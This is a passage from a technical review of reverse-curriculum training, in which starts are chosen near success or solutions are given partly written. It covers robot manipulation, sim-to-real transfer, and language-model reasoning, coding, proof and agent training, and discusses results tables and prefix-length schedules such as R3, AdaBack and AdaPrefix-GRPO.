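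On a task with three blocks, Tao and colleagues' full method succeeded with 20 demonstrations and fewer than ten million steps. Nair and colleagues' method used 100 demonstrations and more than 100 million steps, and its success rate was 39%. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods use different learning algorithms, so the table is the fairer comparison.

Random starts work much better for the animated characters in *DeepMimic*, which calls the technique *reference state initialization*. A character that always began a backflip on the ground would have to learn the take-off before it could reach the landing, but one that sometimes begins in mid-air can learn both at once. *DiffMimic* (2023) trains similar characters with a simulator that supplies gradients. Adding random starts reduced the samples it needed from 14.9 million to 3.8 million for a backflip, and from 7.9 million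 to 1.6 million for walking.

Much of the difference comes from the reward. A character imitating a recorded movement earns reward at every moment for matching the pose, so it learns something wherever it starts, but an arm rewarded only for completing the tower learns nothing from a start that is still too hard.

### Recent work on manipulation

Several recent methods still start near success but choose the starts based on the agent's results. *DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, first tries a genuine start of the task, then up to eight states from one demonstration, roughly from hardest to easiest. It runs four test episodes from each. If all four fail, it tries the next state. If all four succeed, it begins again with a new sequence. If the results are mixed, it runs 50 training episodes from that state.

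Four episodes are enough for a rough filter. A start with a 50% success rate gives mixed results 87.5% of the time, while one with a 1% success rate does so only about 4% of the time.

Bauza and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a simulated arm with a three-fingered hand, which had to insert a plug into a socket:

| Training starts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Genuine starts only | 0% |
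| 80% random states from demonstrations | 0% |
| The same, keeping states with at least one success | 0% |
| The same, keeping only states with mixed results | 97.2% |
| Full method, which also prefers earlier states | 99.6% |

The third row is surprising because that filter also removes the hopeless starts. But it keeps the mastered ones, which can come to make up most of the training data. As the agent improved, its training starts shifted from the end of the demonstrations to the beginning, without any instruction to move backwards. The filter keeps most of the simulated episodes out of the training data.

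Other groups still use fixed stages. *RMTL* (2026) widens the gripper's starting positions over five levels and moves to the next level once the agent reliably solves the current one. Its reward comes from a vision-language model that compares the scene with a description, which gives the agent almost nothing to learn from when the gripper is far from the object.

In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, Wong (2026) moves the start forwards. The program saves states in which the agent has completed part of a task, and begins 30% of episodes just before the part where progress is currently stalled. In a cube-lifting task, 14 of 16 training runs learned something useful, compared with 7 of 16 without the method. In a drawer-opening task, the average success rate rose only from 70.0% to 70.3%, because a few runs went very badly. The method needs neither a demonstration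 nor a goal state, but the agent has to complete the earlier parts by itself at least occasionally.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the backward schedule. Its method, OmniReset, prepares four kinds of start before training: the gripper away from the object, the gripper next to it, the object already in a firm grip, and the object close to its final place. For the last kind, the program puts the object in its final place and knocks it loose with small random forces. Training then draws from all four kinds at random, with no schedule.

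OmniReset solved tasks such as screwing a leg into a table from widely varying starts, while a curriculum based on 100 demonstrations and a version of DeepMimic's method did not. On the harder tasks, those two methods learned to finish from near the goal but not to do the whole task. OmniReset's policy mastered the states near the goal first and the distant ones later, although nobody had arranged them in that order.

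This seems to contradict Tao and colleagues' table, but the conditions were very different. OmniReset runs many simulations in parallel, so even with random starts many episodes begin at a useful distance from the goal. With fewer simulations, it made progress near the goal but not on the full task. Its reward also gives partial credit for bringing the object closer to its place. The methods it was compared with could start only from states in 100 demonstrations, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of varied starts than for the value of ordering them. When simulation is limited and the reward is sparse, the evidence still favours choosing starts by difficulty.

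*Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026) prepares start states in a similar way for a robot that puts steel reinforcing bars into a rack. In simulation, with gravity off, the program pushes an inserted bar out of its slots and records the positions it passes through. Half of the training episodes begin from these positions and half from the free space around the rack.

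### From simulation to physical robots

The finished policy no longer needs resets, so a physical robot can begin from the task's normal starts. Florensa and colleagues left this transfer for future work, and Tao and colleagues also stayed in simulation. Later policies have worked on physical robots, though with very uneven results:

| Method | Task | Simulation, exact positions | Physical robot, cameras |
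|---|---|---|---|
| DemoStart | Lift a plug | 99.7% | 97% |
| DemoStart | Turn a cube | 99.9% | 97% |
| DemoStart | Insert a plug | 99.6% | 64% |
| OmniReset | Insert a peg | 95% | 85% |
| OmniReset | Screw in a table leg | 94% | 56% |
| OmniReset | Insert a drawer | 90% | 15% |

Both groups first trained a policy that received the exact position of every object, information a physical robot lacks. They then recorded this policy in simulation and trained a second network to copy it from camera images. To prepare the network for the real world, they varied the friction, object weight, lighting and colours in the simulation.

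Imitating people did much worse on the hardest tasks. Bauza and colleagues also trained a network to imitate more than 2,000 successful demonstrations on the physical robot, and it inserted the plug in 2% of attempts. Those demonstrations took 27 hours to record, while the 20 simulated demonstrations that DemoStart used for this task took half an hour. In Yin and colleagues' comparison with OmniReset, imitating 100 physical demonstrations per task also succeeded about 2% of the time.

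Success rates in simulation poorly predicted those on the robot. OmniReset's camera policy inserted the drawer in 84% of simulated trials and 15% of physical ones. With the peg, it succeeded more often on the robot (85%) than in simulation (55%), although it needed more than one try in most cases.

Much of the drop in success from simulation to the real robot has little to do with the order of training. When Bauza and colleagues left out the photorealistic images, the robot's success rate at plug insertion fell from 64% to 29%, and with a single camera it fell to 17%. Both versions still succeeded 97% of the time in simulation.

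How smoothly the first policy moves can also matter. Another method, which used hand-designed extra rewards, inserted the plug in 99.2% of simulated attempts. But its jerky movements were hard to copy, and the camera policy succeeded only 1% of the time on the robot. Bauza and colleagues think their own method produces smoother, more consistent behaviour.

*A Single Diffusion-Policy Controller for Multi-Task Block Pushing* (Ma, Balim and colleagues, 2026) follows Florensa and colleagues more closely. A simulated robot learns to push blocks of three shapes to a goal, and the program widens the area of starting positions in ten stages, moving to the next after 50 successes. The physical arm then solved all 36 test tasks, which varied in block shape, block weight, table friction and goal position.

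The curriculum was only part of the reason. The policy was a diffusion model, which builds each action by gradually removing noise, and it still had reasonable success in simulation without the curriculum. A more conventional policy failed completely without the curriculum. Ma and colleagues also caution that pushing a block across a flat surface is forgiving, and that differences between simulation and reality could matter much more in other tasks.

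## Language models: starting from a partly written solution

The basic procedure is easiest to follow on one short problem. A shop pays £200 for five boxes of 24 mugs. Twelve mugs turn out to be broken, and the shop sells the others for £3 each. How much profit does it make? A training set might contain this solution:

1. 5 × 24 = 120 mugs bought
2. 120 − 12 = 108 mugs to sell
3. 108 × 3 = £324 from sales
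4. 324 − 200 = £124 profit

Training on this problem then goes as follows:

1. The trainer cuts the solution at a line break, at first after line 3, and puts lines 1 to 3 after the question as the prefix.
2. The model writes the rest, usually several times.
3. The verifier compares each final answer with 124 and ignores the lines in between.
4. The learning algorithm turns the scores into advantages and updates the model, but only on the tokens that the model wrote itself.
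5. When the model succeeds often enough, the trainer cuts after line 2, then after line 1, and finally supplies only the question.

Leaving the supplied tokens out of the update is called *masking*. If the prefix has $k$ tokens, the sum in the policy-gradient formula begins after them:

$$\sum_{t>k} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why the mask matters. Without it, the prefix would get the same advantage as the text the model wrote after it. If the model got the last subtraction wrong, the update would make the three correct lines in the prefix less likely. If it got the subtraction right, the update would train it to imitate those lines. In the simplest form of GRPO these effects would cancel, because every answer in the group has the same prefix and the advantages add up to zero. They would not cancel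 in PPO, which compares each answer with a separate estimate of the expected reward.

### How the cuts locate the hard line

Suppose the model solves the mug problem at these rates:

| Lines supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 26% |

The sharp drop comes when the model has to write line 2 itself, perhaps because it tends to forget the broken mugs. If a wrong second line never leads to the right answer, the model gets that line right in about 30% of its attempts (0.27 / 0.90). The verifier checks only final answers, but comparing the cuts shows which line causes the failures.

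Starting the model after line 1 also helps training. Most of its failures then come from line 2, so the difference in reward between good and bad answers mainly reflects that line. Xi and colleagues therefore compare their method, R3, to *process supervision*, in which a second model grades every step of a solution. Training such a grader usually requires skilled people to mark individual steps as right or wrong, whereas R3 needs only complete solutions and their final answers.

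The resemblance is only approximate, because the verifier checks only the final answer. In one example that Xi and colleagues chose to show the benefits of R3, the trained model calculates the price of popcorn and ends with "$15 - $19 = $4". The correct price is $4, so the answer earns the full reward, although a grader of individual steps would have rejected that line. The method also becomes less precise as the start moves back, because one reward again covers many lines.

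### Strict stages and mixed starts

Xi and colleagues tested R3 on Llama2-7B in early 2024. Their eight tasks covered school arithmetic, logic puzzles with contradictory information, reading comprehension, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They cut each solution at five or six points, using line breaks where there were any and equal intervals otherwise. They first gave every model supervised fine-tuning on the full solutions, then reinforcement learning with PPO.

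| Training | Average of eight tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.2% | 41.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning from the question | 61.5% | 44.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning in strict reverse stages | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning from all cuts, mixed | 65.6% | 50.5% |

The last average is the one that Xi and colleagues report, although their eight separate scores average 65.9%.

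In the strict version, the model practised from one cut, then moved to the next one back and did not return. During training on GSM8K, Xi and colleagues tested the model from all five distances and saw its accuracy drop markedly whenever the stage changed. They suspect that it overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages and then lost some of what it had learned when the task became harder. On the mug problem, for instance, a model that has only had to write the last line may learn to do one calculation and stop, which gives a wrong answer when two lines are missing.

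They fixed this by treating the stages as separate tasks and training on all of them at once. Each batch then contains some problems that are almost finished, some that are half finished and some with none of the solution given. Accuracy rose steadily from every starting distance, without the drops. This version beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 4.1 points. Strict stages accounted for 1.3 of those points, and mixing added the other 2.8.

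The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Xi and colleagues report the best score from each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Their mixed data set contains five or six entries for every problem, so if they counted passes through the data the same way for every method, the mixed version had several times as many episodes, though many were short. On the harder of the two reading tests, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 61.5%, R3 with five cuts scored 65.0%, and R3 with six cuts scored 68.5%, so half of R3's advantage there depended on one extra cut.

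R3 also worked when the models wrote short Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.2 points across three models. The best model, Codellama-7B, rose from 70.7% to 74.2%.

### Whether a mixture is still a curriculum

Amani and colleagues object that R3 "effectively performs static data augmentation". R3 cuts every solution into pieces before training, treats each piece as a separate example and mixes them together. The starting point doesn't move back as training proceeds, and the model's progress doesn't affect what it practises next.

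This is a fair description of the final version, because a curriculum is an order and the mixture stays the same throughout training. Some order can still appear in what the model learns, as it did with Yin and colleagues' robot arm, because at first only the late starts earn many rewards. The trainer doesn't schedule that order; it results from training.

The R3 results are good evidence for giving a model parts of solutions to finish, but given this objection, they do not show that the start should move back gradually. The comparison with strict stages is slight evidence against moving it gradually, at least for solutions of a few lines. But on the chain of parities, which has 16 dependent steps, the model learned far faster with a schedule that followed its progress than with the mixture.

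### Which parts of R3 mattered

Reaching a correct answer from the question alone is harder than writing a correct last line, but Xi and colleagues conclude that a correct answer should earn the same reward from every start. When they made the reward proportional to the share of the solution that the model had to write, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.5% to 43.7%. It fell to 41.9% with the square of that share and to 44.1% with the square root. Scores on two other tasks fell by two to four points. A fourth rule, which gave smaller rewards for earlier starts, also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, to 45.1%.

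On arithmetic, part of the damage may have a simpler cause. Their standard reward for GSM8K gives 0.2 to a wrong answer if it is a number. If they kept this rule, a model that correctly wrote the last fifth of a solution received 0.2 under the proportional scheme, the same as for a wrong number. Under the squared scheme it received 0.04, a fifth as much as for a wrong number. This cannot explain the losses on the other two tasks, which had no such partial credit.

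In another test, they removed one group of starts at a time:

| Starts removed | GSM8K | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Closest to the end | 48.9% | 71.5% |
| Second closest | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Middle | 47.2% | 66.9% |
| Second furthest | 46.9% | 66.9% |
| Furthest from the end | 44.7% | 65.4% |

In the furthest group, the model gets only the question, so without this group it never practises the task on which it will be tested. Removing the group eliminated the entire gain on MNLI, where the model scored 65.4%, the same as with fine-tuning alone. On GSM8K, the model still improved on fine-tuning by about three points, as much as it gained from practising only on whole problems. Practising on both whole problems and partly written solutions gave an improvement of about nine points.

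R3 was also sensitive to settings unrelated to starting points. Removing the partial credit for numbers lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 44.6%, and setting it to 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2 gave about 45.5%. Doubling the penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version lowered accuracy to 44.1%, and removing that penalty gave 46.6%. Each of these changes removed most or all of the 5.8-point advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues report no similar search over settings for the ordinary method, so careful tuning may account for part of the difference.

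### Mathematics in English, Hindi and Marathi

In *IRIS*, Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to languages with less training text. They collected 29,000 mathematics problems in English, Hindi and Marathi. A large language model wrote out the steps from answers that people had checked, and a translation program produced the Hindi and Marathi versions.

The model first learns by supervised fine-tuning on easy problems, then medium ones, then hard ones. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then trains it to continue partly written solutions. For the mug problem, it would write the last two lines, the last three or all four, after a special marker that signals it to continue.

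Training uses all three versions from the start but favours the easier ones early on. A version that requires the model to write $k$ extra lines gets a weight of $\alpha^k$, where $\alpha$ rises from 0.7 to 1 over the first tenth of training. The three versions of the mug problem therefore start with shares of 46%, 32% and 22%, and then move to a third each. The remaining nine tenths of training use the same even mixture as R3.

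The rewards differ more. A correct final answer earns 2 points. The model can also earn up to 2.5 points for lines that resemble the reference solution, 1 for numbering its steps correctly, and 0.5 for ending with a whole number. The bonus for resemblance shrinks as the model has more to write and disappears when it starts from the question. At the easiest starts, a wrong answer can earn up to 4 points if it gets all the other rewards, although Gupta and colleagues describe the correct answer as the main signal.

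These were the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems of medium difficulty:

| Language | Training problems | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Easy and medium | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| English | All levels | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Hindi | Easy and medium | 54.2% | 70.1% |
| Hindi | All levels | 57.7% | 73.5% |
| Marathi | Easy and medium | 54.0% | 57.5% |
| Marathi | All levels | 55.7% | 59.0% |

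The improvement in Hindi is large. Gupta and colleagues think that English performance dipped after training on the hard problems because they could make only one pass through the data at each level.

The table compares fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the partial solutions contributed. A comparison with ordinary GRPO is more relevant. Gupta and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on a mixture of 80% Marathi and 20% English. With problems of all levels, it scored 56.7%, while IRIS scored 64.2%. Some of that difference may come from IRIS's extra rewards. A simpler reverse curriculum, which used PPO and dropped both the extra rewards and the early preference for easy versions, scored 76.5% in English, below the 86.3% for fine-tuning alone. IRIS scored 81.2%, also below fine-tuning, when it rewarded only correct answers and was otherwise unchanged.

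### Programs

When the solution is a program, the trainer can cut it at better places than after a fixed number of lines. In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut at conditional statements, where a program can take different paths. They reason that each condition is another chance to go wrong.

At first the model receives the problem and most of a correct program, and it writes the rest. The completed program then runs against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for failing to compile. When the model's success on a problem passes a threshold, the start for that problem moves back, so this is a reverse curriculum in the strict sense, unlike R3's final version. The number of stages is the square root of the number of conditional statements, rounded up, so a program with nine of them has three stages.

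Dou and colleagues combined it with a second technique, which leaves out of the update any code that the tests never ran. They trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 7,500 programming problems:

| Training | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 29.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 31.7% |
| PPO, ignoring code that did not run | 34.6% |
| PPO with the reverse curriculum | 35.5% |
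| PPO with both | 36.1% |

The curriculum added 3.8 points to ordinary PPO but only 1.5 when the other technique was already in use. Both techniques reduce the amount of irrelevant code the reward applies to, which may be why their benefits overlap. On the hardest problems, which came from programming competitions, adding the curriculum to the other technique raised the share solved from 7.1% to 8.6%.

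### Proofs

Theorem provers used reverse starts before language models did. *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (2019) describes FLoP, a program that learns which step to take next in a formal proof. If FLoP has a stored proof of a problem, it replays that proof until a set number of steps remain, then has to finish the proof itself. The number starts at one and increases by one each time the success rate across all problems passes a threshold. If there is no stored proof, FLoP starts from the beginning.

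FLoP also updates its demonstrations. If the policy finds a shorter proof than the stored one, FLoP replaces the stored proof. If the policy proves a problem for the first time, FLoP stores the new proof and resets the number of remaining steps to one for every problem, so the policy can learn the new proof starting from its end.

Some systems from 2025 that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, gave their models other kinds of help. During training, *Seed-Prover* (2025) randomly added hints, proofs in ordinary language, proved lemmas or earlier failed attempts to the prompt. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) trained its model to prove a statement directly, from a sketch in ordinary language, or from a summary of what had gone wrong in earlier attempts. A sketch makes the proof easier to find, but in all these cases the model still had to write the whole formal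 proof, whereas a prefix would have supplied part of it.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) instead shortened the task by having a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, split each hard theorem into smaller statements and write them in Lean. The prover practised on these statements, and once it had proved all of them for a theorem, their proofs could be joined into a full proof. This method needs no existing proof, which is an advantage over a reverse curriculum for theorems that nobody has proved, but it does need a useful way to split the theorem. It suits mathematics in Lean because the computer can check each piece separately, whereas the verifier for the mug problem can check only the final number.

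### Agents that act in several steps

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026) observed that researchers had tested training on partial solutions mainly on problems that a model answers in a single response, such as mathematics. They knew much less about training agents this way when the agents use tools, read the results and act again.

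Du and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence with their shopping and household agents. They also addressed the loss of precision that comes with longer episodes. Suppose an agent has mastered the last ten actions of a shopping task and now starts three actions earlier. If it fails, ordinary GRPO blames all thirteen actions equally. Du and colleagues instead split each attempt into an opening of a few actions and a completion, and they judge the two parts separately:

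1. The agent plays eight openings from the same start.
2. The program groups the openings that lead to the same situation.
3. From each different situation, the agent makes two attempts to complete the task.
4. The score of an opening is the success rate from the situation it reached, minus the average over all eight openings.
5. The score of a completion is its own result minus the result of the other completion from the same situation.

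Suppose five openings lead to the right product page and three to a page of search results. Both completions from the product page succeed, but only one of the two from the search results does. The average over the eight openings is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 8, or about 0.81, so openings that reached the product page score +0.19 and the others −0.31. The successful completion from the search results scores +1 and the failed one −1. The two from the product page score zero because their results don't differ, which leaves nothing to learn from comparing them.

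With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the agent bought the right product in 80.2% of cases, compared with 74.7% for the same two-stage training without this scoring. Ordinary GRPO reached 56.8%, and CRPS, another method that starts agents partway along successful runs, reached 61%. The backward stage alone also did better than GRPO and CRPS. On the household tasks, the full method succeeded 90.1% of the time and GRPO 72.8%. Du and colleagues took the figures for GRPO and CRPS from earlier papers, so some of their lead over those methods may come from other details of the training. The comparisons between versions of their own method are more reliable.

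Agents can also use prefixes from their own attempts. Liu and colleagues train coding agents that resume from snapshots. Each training group contains two fresh attempts and three continuations of each. If both fresh attempts fail, the model also writes a corrected first turn for each continuation. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, this method raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 49.4% to 64.0%, while standard GRPO lowered it to 39.3%.

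Zhu and colleagues use prefixes to keep the success rate near 50%. Their program makes eight attempts at each task. If only one or two succeed, it replays the opening of a successful attempt and lets the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the opening of a failed attempt, so the model has to recover from a bad start. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the ordinary method's best score of 27.4% in half the time, and its own best score was 29.5%.

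The head starts on hard problems, the part of the method that resembles a reverse curriculum, contributed the smaller share of the speedup. In a mathematics test with a four-billion-parameter model, ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its peak. Giving the model head starts on hard problems reduced this to 186, and adding bad starts on easy problems reduced it to 110. The method also discards every problem on which all eight attempts fail, because it has no successful opening to replay, even though a supplied solution could help most on those problems.

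## Choosing how much of the solution to reveal, and when to reveal less

A problem's *response curve* plots the model's success rate against the prefix ratio, showing how much a prefix of each length helps. On very hard problems, such as the five that Setlur and colleagues plotted, the success rate jumps from near zero once the prefix contains the deciding idea. Most prefix lengths are of little use on such problems, because every attempt fails if the prefix stops short of the idea, and nearly every attempt may succeed if it goes well past it.

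As more of the solution is revealed, the average success rate over many problems rises much more smoothly than the rate on a single problem, because the jump comes at a different place in each solution. This makes the average easy to control but also misleading. Suppose the success rate on every problem jumps from 0% to 100%, and the jumps are spread evenly along the solutions. If the trainer reveals half of every solution, the average success rate is 50%, but the answers in each group are all right or all wrong, so the model learns nothing.

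A longer prefix usually helps, but in about 6% of Beliaev's comparisons between neighbouring prefix lengths, the longer one had the lower success rate. Most of these cases involved long prefixes in a style unlike the model's own. Chance probably accounts for some of the cases, since his initial test used only four attempts per problem at each length.

### Why trainers aim for half right

Salimans and Chen moved the start back whenever their agent's success rate reached 20%. Recent methods for language models more often try to hold the rate near 50% by giving more help when it is too low and less when it is too high.

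One argument for 50% comes from the advantages in GRPO. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct answer has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one has $-p$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. The average squared advantage is a rough measure of how strongly the group changes the model:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when half the answers are correct, 0.09 when a tenth are, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is.

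Another argument counts the comparisons that a group offers. If $k$ of eight answers are correct, they form $k(8-k)$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

| Correct answers out of 8 | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct–incorrect pairs | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

Zhu and colleagues, who give both arguments, note that three or five correct answers still provide 94% of the maximum number of pairs, so a trainer gains little by insisting on exactly four. They also caution that the arguments concern only the information in the rewards, while the update also depends on the text of the answers.

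Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the best success rate at 50% but makes rare successes count for more. A single correct answer among eight then has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct answer when there are four. Beliaev avoids the division for this reason.

He also concedes that a model may learn less from a 50% success rate on the last few lines of a solution than from the same rate on a whole problem. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, go further and argue that the success rate alone is not enough to choose the best prefix. In their method, the model learns from the whole successful answer, including the prefix, so a long prefix trains it on a lot of text that it would not have written.

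Wang and colleagues choose the prefix with the largest product $dS$. Here $d$ is the chance that the model completes the prefix correctly in its own way, and $S$ is the *surprisal* of the rest of the recorded solution, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write it. They prove that this prefix brings the training answers almost as close as possible to the correct answers that the model would produce by itself.

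Suppose a long prefix gives a success rate of 50% and leaves a surprisal of 30, while a shorter one gives 25% and leaves 80. Multiplying success rate by surprisal gives 15 for the long prefix and 20 for the shorter one, so the rule selects the shorter prefix, even though the longer one meets the 50% target exactly.

This happened in training too. Late in one run, prefixes that left about a quarter of the solution's surprisal led to success 44% of the time, and those that left about half led to success 24% of the time. The prefixes that left half still scored higher on the combined measure, and the program came to select them most often. When Wang and colleagues used the success rate alone instead of the full rule, a four-billion-parameter model solved 95 of 150 competition problems within 12 attempts, down from 101, and an eight-billion-parameter model solved 96, down from 105. These differences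 are modest. The argument is also weaker for methods that mask the prefix, because they never train the model on the prefix.

### One schedule for every problem

The simplest schedules don't depend on the model's results. In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give a prefix to one attempt in eight and start the other seven from the question. They draw the prefix ratio at random from a range whose upper limit is fixed and whose lower limit falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over 500 training steps. The lower limit follows a cosine curve, changing slowly at both ends and passing 0.5 halfway. Prefixes therefore contain nearly the whole solution early in training and can be long or short later.

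In tests with two model sizes, this schedule did better than drawing random lengths from the whole range throughout training. Random lengths still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

Most of the method's benefit, however, came from training on part of the prefix rather than from the starting points. The model also trains on the fifth of the prefix tokens where it is most uncertain about what comes next. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 51.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues masked the whole prefix, so that the model trained on none of it, the average fell to 45.4%.

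One possible reason is that only one attempt in eight had a prefix. Another is that the algorithm compared attempts in the same group that had different starts. If only the prefixed attempt succeeds, the algorithm gives its continuation all the credit, although the difficult part may have been in the prefix. In Setlur and colleagues' method, by contrast, all the attempts in a group begin from the same prefix.

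*MOER* (2026) also shortens its prefixes on a schedule, after giving the model an expert's full reasoning for 50 steps. Answers with a prefix stay more accurate than unaided ones, but the gap closes during training. This would happen in any case, because a prefixed problem turns into the original problem as its prefix shrinks to nothing, but *MOER* interprets it as a sign that the model has absorbed the expert's reasoning.

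### Lengths fixed for each problem

Setlur and colleagues cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of its length, and keep those prefixes throughout training. A quarter of their training problems have no prefix. Fixed prefixes can be prepared in advance, but they reveal too much as the model improves. When Beliaev tested fixed lengths, by the middle of training the model was solving most problems in all eight attempts and still failing some hard ones every time, so it could learn nothing from either group.

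Adjusting the help during training can also make results worse. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) describes a recommendation system that finds the shortest useful hint for each example once, before reinforcement learning, and then keeps it. Recomputing the hints during training gave slightly better results on a few measures but worse ones on most. The paper attributes this to the changing hints, which keep changing the task the model is learning. Recommendation is very different from mathematics, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more adaptive schedule must be better.

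### Searching for the right length

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) divides each solution into equal segments and begins with one pass through the data without hints. After each pass, it reveals one more segment for problems with no correct answers and one fewer for problems with at least one.

This rule settles well below a 50% success rate. With eight attempts per problem, it is equally likely to add or remove a segment when the success rate is about 8%, because at that rate all eight attempts fail about half the time. The rule is also slow. If a problem needs four segments, the model fails it throughout the first four passes.

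AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, can make larger jumps. It stores a lower and an upper limit on the prefix ratio for each problem, initially 0 and 1. Each time a problem comes up, AdaBack draws a random ratio between its limits, has the model make eight attempts, and compares their average reward with a threshold, normally 0.5.

- If the reward is below the threshold, the ratio becomes the new lower limit.
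- Otherwise the ratio becomes the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to 0.

Here are three updates for one problem:

| Visit | Limits before | Ratio drawn | Correct answers | Limits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 2 of 8 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.80 | 6 of 8 | 0 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 1 of 8 | 0.30 to 0.80 |

AdaBack resets the lower limit after the second visit, whereas an ordinary binary search would have kept it at 0.60. AdaBack does this because the model keeps improving, so a prefix that was too short earlier may now be long enough.

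The upper limit never rises, so a lucky set of attempts can lower it too soon. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time from a short prefix. It will get at least four of eight attempts right about 6% of the time. When that happens, the program will never again give it a longer prefix for that problem. The model may then learn little from the problem until practice on other problems has made it easier.

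Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on pretrained Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters. Their benchmarks, from easiest to hardest, were GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and DeepScaleR. R3 is Xi and colleagues' mixture of starting points.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 1B | MATH, 3B | DeepScaleR, 1B | DeepScaleR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 7.9% | 63.7% | 6.4% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
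| Fine-tuning, then RL | 36.7% | 72.7% | 7.4% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| R3 | 41.5% | 74.2% | 7.8% | 19.2% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| AdaBack | 39.2% | 73.3% | 9.1% | 19.1% | 9.0% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then AdaBack | 43.2% | 70.7% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 9.5% | 12.5% |

AdaBack beat plain reinforcement learning in every column, including by 31 points on GSM8K with the smaller model. Fine-tuning on the recorded solutions before reinforcement learning is a fairer baseline, because plain reinforcement learning doesn't use those solutions. AdaBack beat that baseline by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. These scores are averages over the last five checkpoints of training, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

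The gains were larger on some unfamiliar tasks. Amani and colleagues joined pairs of GSM8K problems to make longer ones, which the three-billion-parameter model never learned to solve with plain reinforcement learning. It scored 42.7% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and 49.2% with AdaBack alone. On a version with all numbers in base 7, AdaBack alone scored 43.9%, slightly below the 45.4% for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but AdaBack after fine-tuning scored 49.9%.

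R3 did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K, which Amani and colleagues attribute to the format of the solutions. Each step in a GSM8K solution has its own line, so R3 can cut cleanly between steps, while AdaBack cuts at random points. Solutions in the other two collections have long, irregular steps and blocks of formulas, which make R3's cuts less reliable. Amani and colleagues add that a mixture works well when a training set already has many easy examples, and that an easy-to-hard order matters more when easy examples are rare.

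Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them because the two methods differ both in where they cut the solution and in how they choose the prefix length. AdaBack's clearest advantage over R3 is still on the chain of parities.

### Adjusting the length by feedback

AdaBack needs each problem to come up many times in training. With large data sets, most problems come up too rarely, so it has to rely on average limits from other problems, as Amani and colleagues acknowledge.

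AdaPrefix-GRPO (Beliaev, July 2026) uses the average success rate from the start. In the main experiment, each problem comes up only two or three times, so its own results give little information about the right prefix length. But ten training steps produce 5,120 answers across 640 problems. Every ten steps, the program uses these answers to estimate the average success rate and adjusts a *base ratio* that all the problems share.

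It makes the adjustment with the secant method, which draws a straight line through the two latest measurements and finds where the line crosses the target:

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + (\tau - s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t - \rho_{t-1}}{s_t - s_{t-1}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the base ratio, $s$ is the measured success rate and $\tau$ is the target, normally 0.5. Suppose a ratio of 0.60 gave 70% success and a ratio of 0.55 then gave 65%. The formula gives

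$$0.55 + (0.50-0.65)\times\frac{0.55-0.60}{0.65-0.70} = 0.40.$$

The program limits each change to 0.05, so it sets the next ratio to 0.50.

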